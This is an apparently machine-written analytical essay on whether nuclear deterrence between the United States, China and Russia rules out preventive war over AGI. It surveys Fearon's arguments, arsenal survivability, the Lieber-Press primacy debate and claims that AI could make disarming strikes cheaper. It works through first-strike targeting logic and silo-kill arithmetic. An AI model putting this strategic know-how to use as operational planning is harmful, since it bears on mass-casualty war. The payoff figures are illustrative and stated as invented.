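# Nuclear deterrence and preventive war over AI between nuclear powers

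## The argument that nuclear retaliation forbids preventive war over AI

A preventive war over artificial intelligence (AI) would be a war that a state starts because it is losing the race to build advanced AI and wants to stop its rival before the gap becomes permanent. The attack could be a missile strike on data centers, sabotage, a cyberattack or the killing of researchers. Most of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though the term often covers superintelligence as well. The main reason to doubt that such a war will happen is that the likely parties have nuclear weapons and can each destroy the other's cities even after absorbing an attack. Whoever began the war would probably not survive it as a functioning state.

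Analysts have in mind the rivalry between the United States and China, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) do in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China is therefore the "lagging state" in most scenarios and the United States the "leading state", though the reasoning would hold if their positions were swapped. Russia is also relevant because it has the world's largest nuclear stockpile.

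### Why a shift in power can cause war

War damages both sides, so in principle there is always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, because no authority above states can enforce such a promise.

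For example, suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100 to each. The lagging state has an even chance of winning a war this year, and each side loses 10 by fighting, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either. Both should therefore prefer an even split, which gives each 50. But suppose the lagging state's chance of winning will drop to one in ten once its rival has AGI. Fighting will then be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the lagging state, and the leading state can take nearly everything without fighting. The leading state may promise today, even sincerely, to keep to the even split. The lagging state still has to compare the 40 it can get by fighting now with whatever a much stronger rival will choose to leave it later. A concession made today could make up the difference, but only if it were large enough and the stronger side could not later take it back.

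The trouble in this example comes from the size and speed of the shift, since nobody is mistaken about the facts or unusually aggressive. Many people expect AGI to cause a large, fast shift.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, whereas it strikes preemptively because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, with Arab armies massing on its borders, is the usual textbook case of preemption, while its bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. The distinction matters because a state that preempts thinks war will come within hours or days whatever it does, while a state considering preventive war could wait another year and is acting on a forecast that may be wrong. An attack on a rival's AI program would ordinarily be preventive. It would start to count as preemptive only if the attacker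 thought its rival was about to use AGI against it.

### How a nuclear arsenal survives an attack

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that so long as two nuclear powers can each credibly threaten a second strike, a first strike "would be suicidal". Each side can then destroy the other's cities no matter which strikes first, a condition called mutual vulnerability or mutual assured destruction. The way to escape it would be counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A counterforce attack that left the enemy unable to retaliate would be a disarming first strike, and the nuclear powers have built their arsenals largely to make such a strike impossible.

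Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy, because an attacker has to find them first. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet compared with the background noise of the ocean. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the same podcast, pointed out that the attacker must find every boat at the same moment. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, their survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that an American submarine carries 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, so a single boat that escapes could deliver 80 warheads or more.

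Russia and China, unlike the United States, have mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles along roads. They survive by moving often and by hiding under netting and bridges or in tunnels. Like submarines, they depend on the enemy not knowing where they are.

Missile silos are fixed and visible to satellites. They are protected partly by concrete and steel and partly by the number of warheads needed to destroy them. The United States has cut each of its 400 land-based missiles to a single warhead, so an attacker must use at least one warhead, and in practice probably more, to eliminate one. China has about 320 launchers in its newer silos but, on Kristensen and Korda's estimate, only some 150 warheads for them. An attacker that could not tell which silos were loaded would have to target them all. But one missile with multiple warheads may destroy the missiles in as many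 as ten silos. The last protection is therefore launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Strictly speaking, this is not a second strike, and a false alarm could start the war it is meant to deter. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards such a posture, with satellites that can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three or four minutes.

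Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, especially without warning. They survive by taking off on warning or by scattering among many airfields, and unlike missiles they can turn back. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025. That same year, Russia spread much of its bomber fleet over three additional bases.

Lalwani named two ways to defeat a second strike besides destroying the weapons: disabling the nuclear command and control that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response, and building missile defenses good enough to stop any missiles the victim manages to launch.

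### The American, Russian and Chinese arsenals

SIPRI estimated its January 2026 figures by counting the warheads assigned to each kind of launcher, including those in storage. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| Warheads, January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles | 1,895 | 928 | 72 |
| Land-based missiles | 800 | 1,092 | 509 |
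| Bombers | 805 | 586 | 20 |
| Shorter-range and other | 200 | 1,794 | 19 |
| Total stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of which deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |

The last row sets China apart. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Nuclear Notebook, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that China stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. Some US officials have told them that Chinese submarines on patrol carry armed missiles, but this is unconfirmed. Storing warheads separately makes China's arsenal safer from accident and theft but more exposed to a surprise attack than the American or Russian one, and China is the country that is behind in AI.

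China is expanding its arsenal quickly. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes would still be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. Earlier US forecasts give reason for caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have over 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s. Today's total is also uncertain, since Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

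No treaty now limits any of the three. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and, to prevent a sudden expansion, no more than 800 launchers in total, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. (The deployed totals in the table are above 1,550 largely because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year. The United States declined, and one of its officials, Christopher Yeaw, called New START a "bad deal", according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Another American official, Thomas DiNanno, argued that the old limits no longer made sense while one nuclear power was expanding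 its arsenal. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him with approval.

Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now. If it chose to exceed them, it could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. This would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and perhaps several years for land-based missiles. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Knox (2026) estimates that the two countries could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. With more warheads deployed, more would survive an attack, but an attacker would also have more to use against silos and bases. And without the treaty's data exchanges, each side knows less about the other's forces.

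### The argument in four premises

The deterrence argument, applied to a lagging state that is thinking of attacking its rival's AI program, runs as follows.

1. The victim would regard a preventive attack on its AI program as an attack on its vital interests.
2. The victim would escalate, if necessary to nuclear weapons.
3. Enough of the victim's nuclear weapons would survive to do the attacker unacceptable harm.
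4. The attacker's leaders know all this.

If the premises are true, no sane leader would start the war. The commitment problem remains, since the leading state still cannot bind itself, but the risk of nuclear retaliation makes fighting much less attractive. In the example above, suppose retaliation would reduce the attacker's payoff by 1,000, ten times what is at stake, and has probability *q*. Fighting now is worth 40 − 1,000*q* and waiting is worth 0, so attacking is better only if *q* is below 4 percent. The argument therefore requires only a modest chance of retaliation.

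Nuclear weapons also make waiting less frightening, because a lagging state that can still destroy its rival's cities has little reason to fear conquest, however far behind it falls. Winter-Levy gave the example of Russia. Its economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, yet the United States still cannot coerce it on matters it cares about enough. In such contests, he said, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power. Fearon himself, in his 2025 contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects mutual vulnerability to persist after AGI arrives.

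The main reply targets this second effect. Suppose the lagging state believes that AGI will let its rival disarm it, and values living at that rival's mercy at −500 instead of 0. Attacking is then the better choice whenever 40 − 1,000*q* is greater than −500, which means whenever the chance of retaliation is below 54 percent. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why two people can agree that retaliation is likely and still disagree about whether a desperate state would risk it.

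The dispute over the first two premises is about whether an attack on data centers would bring nuclear retaliation. Russia's published doctrine of 2024 allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, but a government would have to decide whether losing some computing facilities posed such a threat. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, which on its face rules out using them in response to a conventional strike on its AI program. Recent evidence also suggests that escalation is far from automatic. In May 2025 India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and Kristensen and Korda report that both countries took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. The second premise is also at issue when a lagging state leaves the data centers alone and threatens nuclear war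 unless its rival stops work, because the threat is only as credible as the state's willingness to escalate over AI.

The third premise is the one that AI itself could affect. It would be almost trivially true if a lagging state bombed only data centers, since the leading state's missiles and submarines would be untouched. It becomes contentious when the attacker also tries to disarm its victim, especially if the attacker is the state with AGI. Whether the premise holds then depends on whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles, make missile defense work or block a retaliatory order. It also depends on how quickly AGI would lead to fielded weapons, compared with the time the other side needs to counter them, and on how few surviving warheads would still deter. An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a long contest between hiders and finders in which advanced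 AI could help either side. It could help hiders, for instance, by running decoys that imitate a submarine.

The fourth premise, about belief, can fail even if the other three hold. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said that the text would not force anyone to comply. The declaration is weak evidence for the premise because a leader who privately believed in a disarming strike could have signed it just as easily. Korda doubts that leaders in increasingly authoritarian systems will receive accurate information in a nuclear crisis, or act rationally on it. Two things bear on the premise more directly than any declaration. One is how governments acted in the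 past when they expected to lose their deterrent or their lead. The other is the argument by Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if no such strike were technically possible.

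## The view that mutual vulnerability will survive AGI

James Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would cause a large, fast shift in power between nuclear states. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or dictate to it on matters the rival considers vital. If he is right, a lagging state has little reason to start a war over the race. He uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary claims about all of them.

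### From wrestling to bidding

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could do terrible harm to the enemy's population. Nuclear weapons removed this step, so a state that has lost every battle can still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this is the main way nuclear weapons changed war.

Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. In an earlier age it would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Now, Fearon argues, its warheads make it quite secure against invasion, and a far larger American arsenal has not enabled Washington to stop its weapons program. But the warheads may not fully explain its security. Fearon acknowledges that North Korea could also devastate Seoul with conventional missiles, and nobody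 invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006, though for much of that time it had Soviet as well as Chinese protection. The example is better evidence that nuclear weapons help a weak state resist coercion. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still have little ability to make it do what they want.

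Fearon compares a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side willing to run the higher risk wins, as in Winter-Levy's "balance of nerves".

A simple model shows why wealth and armies do not affect the outcome. Suppose a state can concede, which is worth 0, or hold out and accept a probability *p* of nuclear war. If the prize is worth *v* and nuclear war would do the state harm *C*, holding out is worth at most (1 − *p*)*v* − *pC*, so the highest risk the state will accept is *v*/(*v* + *C*). If the harm to each side is 1,000, a state that values the prize at 100 will accept a risk of up to 9 percent, while a rival that values it at 20 will stop at 2 percent. The rival loses even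 if it has ten times as many tanks, because tanks do not appear in the formula. AGI would help the rival only if it reduced the harm nuclear war would do to the rival itself. If that harm fell to 100, the rival would accept a risk of nearly 17 percent and win.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Fearon thinks AGI would have to give a state either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A bigger economy or better drones would not be enough. He grants that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. It might also create new ways to hurt a distant population, but nuclear powers can already do that to each other.

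Some people who are more worried about AGI accept this reasoning, within limits. An article in Lawfare argues that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* says that even a "wonder weapon" that overturned the military balance would leave several obstacles to turning military power into political results.

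Nuclear war is still possible in the auction model. Fearon expects the risk to rise with how much the two sides care about the issue in dispute, and he gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples. If American and Chinese leaders came to regard AGI itself as a matter of survival, both would bid high, but he argues that they would be mistaken to see it that way.

### What a superintelligence could not do

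Critics can always answer Fearon by imagining a more powerful AI. If a country disconnects its nuclear command network from the internet, they can reply that AGI might brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He points out that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit, even racing to build it would be foolish, since nobody could trust their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. He therefore tries to identify some things that no intelligence could do.

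AGI could not travel faster than light or break any other law of physics. It also could not predict a choice that someone makes at random. If a general picks a line of attack by flipping a coin in a private room, AGI cannot know the result before the order goes out, because it has no access to the information it would need. Fearon extends the point to complex events, such as whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028. Nobody can predict this, and more intelligence would not help much, because the outcome depends on a vast number of small interactions that nobody can observe.

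These limits apply more to prediction than to detection. A satellite overhead can still detect a missile truck whose crew picks its route by coin flip. Random routes protect the truck only while the attacker's sensor coverage has gaps, so the strength of Fearon's argument depends partly on how good sensors become.

He also doubts that AGI could quickly reorganize large institutions. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and a military that knows how to use it, and at every stage people with different interests and private knowledge have to agree on thousands of small decisions. Some problems of collective choice have no solution. Arrow's theorem, for example, proves that no method of combining individual preferences can meet a few modest conditions at once. For weapons, this institutional limit seems the weakest of those he proposes, because armies and arms factories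 work largely by command, and AI systems that did the design and production themselves would leave fewer people to coordinate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, suggests that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s.

### Why nobody can test a disarming strike

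In his best argument, Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success beforehand. A strike against a well-prepared nuclear power would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. That would involve thousands of uncertain steps, many of which depend on hardware working exactly as intended. An air traffic system is also very complex, but it runs every day and its operators learn from its faults, whereas a disarming strike would happen only once.

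Much depends on that estimate. Suppose the attacker must destroy 100 hidden targets and its chance of destroying each is independent of the others. If that chance is 99.9 percent per target, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent, this falls to 37 percent. At 90 percent, it is practically zero, and about ten targets will survive to retaliate. An attacker who has never tried such a strike may be unable to tell these cases apart. Failures are also unlikely to be independent in practice, since a single mistaken assumption about how submarines behave could leave all of them intact.

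Cyberwarfare adds to the doubt. A state planning an elaborate operation cannot rule out that its enemy has already penetrated its systems, and Fearon thinks this could slightly favor peace if both sides were about equally exposed. The attacker also cannot be sure that its own malware will work. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state could not safely test an attack on a rival's nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a real attack. It would have to practice on a model of the network, and the model's accuracy would depend on how much the state knew about a closely guarded system.

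Nikita Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the claim strongly enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Complete certainty would also require knowing that the system had identified every decoy.

### Countermeasures, and the exception for very fast progress

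Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in their *Foreign Affairs* article *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, reach much the same conclusion as Fearon by considering how the threatened state would respond. They accept that AI could plausibly help an attacker destroy the state's nuclear weapons, disable its command and control or intercept its missiles. But the state would react, as nuclear powers have since the start of the atomic age, and many of its options are cheap. It could hang nets over roads, build decoys, drive its launchers faster or feed false data to the attacker's sensors. Edward Geist of RAND even expects AI to be so useful for deception that it could become a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

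The contest favors the defender because the attacker must be almost certain of finding all of the defender's nuclear forces, whereas the defender only has to create doubt, which it can often do without advanced AI of its own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, but they are less optimistic about the side effects. A state that fears for its missiles may build more warheads, hand launch authority to lower-ranking officers or reduce the number of steps needed to fire. All of these make accidents and escalation more likely.

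Their argument assumes that the defender has time to react. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that a "window of vulnerability" opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. This could happen if AI systems improved themselves from below human level to far above it within months, or at a slower pace of progress if the threatened government were slow to respond. The Soviet Union, for example, was slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked them better than people commonly realize, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

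The most worrying case is an advance that the other side cannot see. Filling an ocean with sensors or building a national missile defense takes years of visible work, so the rival can see it coming and prepare. If AI instead allowed the United States to extract much more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, China might not know that anything had changed and would have no particular reason to move its launchers differently. A lagging state unaware of such an advance would not start a preventive war over it, so the immediate danger would be that the leading state was tempted to use its advantage. But once leaders know that invisible advances are possible, they may suspect one when none has happened.

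*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the *Columbia*-class missile submarine to illustrate how slowly major weapon systems change. The United States began building the first one in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031 and expects to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerates science, that schedule may be too slow to keep up with new ways of finding submarines. The paper nevertheless concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve some means of unacceptable retaliation, though this would risk an arms race. Nets and decoys are the defender's cheapest countermeasures, and they are also the most likely to be ready because they take much less time to build than submarines.

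Winter-Levy thinks that some obstacles would remain even if AI improved extremely fast. A military would still have to absorb the technology, change its doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming its rival. Leaders would still worry about legitimacy and public consent. But he said it was unknowable how long these obstacles would last, and Lalwani said that very fast progress "could really change the calculus". This exception is therefore important to anyone who expects AI to automate AI research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the early stages of that automation may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering.

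### Whether better simulation could replace a test

If AI made simulations far more accurate, an attacker might no longer need a real test. The US warhead program is a partial precedent. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, and for decades afterward it certified its warheads using computer models and laboratory experiments. But it had data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and it was modeling its own warheads. Nobody has data from past disarming strikes, and an attacker would have to model an arsenal that its enemy is hiding.

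An attacker can rehearse more than Fearon's argument suggests. It can test-fire missiles at dummy targets. It can also follow submarines in peacetime and check its predictions of where they will go, and years of correct predictions would be real evidence that it can locate them. But it cannot practice carrying out the whole attack at once against an enemy who is fighting back.

Better simulation would reduce errors of reasoning, but it would not reveal how many decoys China has built or what orders its submarine captains carry, which the attacker would have to learn by spying. The argument from untestability therefore depends largely on secrecy, and it would weaken if AI made espionage much more effective. An attacker that had stolen its rival's war plans could simulate them quite well, though it would have to wonder whether the rival had planted them. Fearon's claim that nobody could justifiably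 be confident in a disarming strike looks sound for the kinds of AI and intelligence-gathering that exist now, but it does not describe a permanent limit.

Leaders may also trust AI more or less than they should. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when people overestimate how well it works and stop looking for its errors, a habit known as automation bias. Later, people can distrust a system that has become reliable. The article also gives reasons to expect caution. Modern militaries test their systems strictly, and doubts about whether they can validate AI are a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. But an untested forecast could still mislead a leader, because no test would have exposed its faults.

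### Leaders who would gamble, and fear in a crisis

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that helps to show what the argument assumes about leaders. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails and *I* the up-front cost. If waiting is worth 0, striking pays only when the value of success is greater than

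(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, a leader who is 95 percent sure of success would strike for a prize worth 63. One who is only 50 percent sure would need a prize worth 1,020. Fearon's argument implies that leaders cannot justifiably be sure that π is high, and most would find that reason enough not to strike. But it does not prove that π is low, and a leader who likes risk might strike well below the threshold. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, but he says that it cannot be ruled out and that strategists have argued about reckless leaders since the nuclear age began. His only remedy is to make retaliatory forces harder to destroy.

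Desperation also lowers the threshold for acting. If waiting is worth −500, as in the earlier example, the leader who is 50 percent sure will act for a prize worth only 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and assumes that the first state to get AGI will dominate its rivals completely, so nobody can threaten a second strike. Fearon disputes this assumption. Winter-Levy had another reason to doubt that leaders would think this way. He told 80,000 Hours that they know what nuclear war looks like, while the consequences of losing an AI race are much harder to picture. This may restrain them today, but it would restrain them less if a rival's AI began producing impressive weapons.

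Fearon considers fear in a crisis more dangerous than a planned attack. Suppose shooting first would reduce the enemy's retaliation from 300 warheads to 30. In peacetime this would be no reason to attack, since 30 warheads would still be a catastrophe. But if leaders believe nuclear war is about to begin anyway, 30 is much better than 300. The enemy's leaders can reason the same way, and each side's fear then gives the other more reason to fire. Each side only needs to believe that going first is better than going second. It does not need to trust a forecast that a strike will disarm its enemy completely, so the argument from untestability is weak here.

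Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis, a point close to Mueller's. A strike launched out of such worries would be preemption, not preventive war. But a limited preventive attack, such as the bombing of a few data centers, could create the crisis that leads to a preemptive strike.

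## The view that a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

James Fearon argues that mutual vulnerability will last, on the assumption that a disarming first strike will remain infeasible. The opposing view is that such a strike has been possible but too expensive, and that a state with a large lead in AI could lower the cost enough to attempt one. That state would then have nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm every rival without suffering serious retaliation. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States was already close to nuclear primacy. Many of their critics' objections also apply to the newer argument about AI.

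### The 2006 model of a first strike on Russia

For *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Lieber and Press ran a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia, using unclassified formulas that defense analysts had used for decades. They aimed the most accurate warheads at the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones at the forces that could react soonest. Russia's radar network had a gap facing the Pacific, so they also assigned every Russian weapon system at least one submarine warhead or cruise missile, weapons that would give Moscow almost no warning. In the longer version of the study, *The End of MAD?* (2006), the attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets.

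In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, missile submarine and intercontinental missile. This remained true if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. Lieber and Press added that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that they were not predicting one.

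Their result depends on catching Russia at its peacetime level of alert, with its submarines in port, its mobile missiles in their garrisons and its leaders unable to order a launch in time. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School, one of the critics in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), replied that these assumptions had determined the model's outcome in advance. He also argued that a disarming strike might be feasible in calm times, when no president would have a reason to order one. A crisis might give a president a reason, but Russia would then send submarines to sea and disperse its mobile missiles, so the strike would no longer be feasible.

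Pavel Podvig, in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), made a similar point and also disputed many of the facts. He thought, for example, that missiles launched from the Pacific could not reach all the necessary targets. Lieber and Press agreed with him that a surprise attack in peacetime was very unlikely and that an alert would make Russia's forces less vulnerable. But they thought the alert itself could be dangerous, because if China dispersed its missiles in a crisis, the United States might strike first in the belief that China was about to fire.

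Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, accepted that American submarine missiles could probably destroy Russia's silos before Russia could launch on warning. But the margin was between a few seconds and a few minutes, so a cautious American planner would have to assume that Russia might fire in time. This seems the most damaging criticism, because the model could correctly predict the most likely outcome and still be a poor basis for a decision.

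Both arsenals have also changed since 2006. The United States now deploys about 1,770 warheads, so it would have to load many more from storage to carry out the attack modeled in 2006, unless better accuracy reduced the number it needed. China had 18 intercontinental missiles in 2006, all unfueled and with their warheads in storage, and Lieber and Press expected the American advantage over it to last a decade or more. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), they described China as on track to double its deliverable warheads to about 700 within a few years.

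### Better accuracy and better sensors

States protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them. In 2017 Lieber and Press made the broader argument that technology was eroding the first two protections and that arms reductions had weakened the third. Their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

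The effect grows when an attacker aims several warheads at each silo. Suppose it aims three at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. With 1985 warheads, about 150 silos would survive. With today's warheads, there is an 82 percent chance that no silos would survive.

Cold War planners worried that the explosion of one warhead would destroy or deflect the next, a problem they called fratricide. Lieber and Press think accuracy has removed it, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. The first warhead either destroys the silo, making the second unnecessary, or fails in flight without exploding near the target, leaving the second a clear path. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to cause little fallout. Reducing fallout matters politically because Wirtz thought the 2006 attack might kill or injure about 25 million Russians.

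A defender can reverse some of this. In one case in Leitenberg (2026), hardening a silo to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch would probably cancel the attacker's capability if accuracy and explosive power stayed the same. The evidence about hidden forces is also weaker than the evidence about silos. Ludvik, who accepts the general trend, points out that Lieber and Press had to use Cold War data on submarines because current data are secret. For mobile missiles, Lieber and Press modeled sensor coverage of North Korea's roads, and they conceded in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

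In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press wrote that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given enough time and motivation. In their 2017 summary, they expected powerful states to manage this and weaker ones to struggle. A large AI gap could matter because it might put a great power in the weaker group.

### Deterrence as a matter of cost

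Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a large AI lead could allow a state to disarm a nuclear rival. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a commentary for the newsletter AI Frontiers, he writes that an attacker would have to simultaneously prevent launch on warning, destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that all of this is physically possible, but that doing it on the necessary scale has always cost too much.

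His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is set in the mid-2030s, when he expects AI systems to do most programming and office work, run around the clock and share knowledge. Engineers would use them to design cheaper interceptors, guidance systems and satellites, including satellites that use radar and lasers to look for submarines. He does not assume superintelligence or any progress in robotics. He also thinks the 2006 attack would still largely work against an unalerted Russia, although Russia has since closed the gap in its radar coverage and improved its air defenses.

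His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. Suppose the lagging state can build another missile for $1 million, and the leading state needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If the lagging state adds 100 missiles for $100 million, the leading state must spend $1 billion to stop them. Now suppose AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. The leading state can then stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million, and the lagging state can no longer preserve its deterrent by building more missiles.

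This example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale estimates that a current American interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting an incoming warhead. If misses are independent, the leading state needs six such interceptors to be 99 percent sure of stopping one warhead. A missile with four warheads would then require 24 interceptors, costing $2.4 million, and the ratio would favor the lagging state again. At these prices the ratio favors the leading state only if it can stop each missile with fewer than ten interceptors. To do that it would need more reliable interceptors, or ones that hit the missile before it releases its warheads.

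### Secret and open buildups

A leading state could prepare for a disarming strike in secret or in public, and Pimpale thinks the two approaches would end differently. In a secret buildup, it would hide its weapons, perhaps by disguising them as civilian satellites, and then attack without warning. Its rival would have no reason to take countermeasures, and most of the rival's forces would be in known places. But a spy could expose the plan at any time. The leading state would also gain nothing unless it started a nuclear war, which would kill many people and risk a missile getting through in return.

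In an open buildup, the leading state would show its rival what it was building and rely on the threat. The rival might give in without a fight, and there would be no secret for spies to expose. But the rival would also have time to respond, and Pimpale grants that keeping some ability to retaliate is usually much easier than defending against retaliation. He still expects the leading state to stay ahead because its better AI would help it answer each countermeasure quickly.

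Pimpale's plan faces Wirtz's dilemma. He thinks missile defense makes the plan viable because it would deal with the weapons that the first strike missed. But he also says that nobody could disguise large numbers of interceptors on the ground or in space. Building them would give a rival reason to disperse its mobile missiles and keep more submarines at sea, which would remove the easy targets that a surprise attack depends on.

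It is also unclear how much coercion nuclear primacy would allow. Jeffrey Lantis, in the same exchange as Wirtz, observed that overwhelming nuclear superiority had not enabled the United States to stop the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs. Lieber and Press replied that American superiority had helped force the Soviet Union to back down over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and over Cuba in 1962, and that it could help again when American stakes were high. The Soviet cases are closer to the one Pimpale imagines because they involved a rival great power. But Lieber and Press also cite Soviet accounts suggesting that Moscow put missiles in Cuba to escape American primacy, which would mean that primacy helped cause the crisis.

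### How much of the cost AI could remove

In an AI Frontiers commentary, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that AI could make weapons much cheaper.

| Type of cost | Share of spending | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers, plus test facilities, propellant and hardware |
| Administration and sales | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
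| Production and launch | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials, components |

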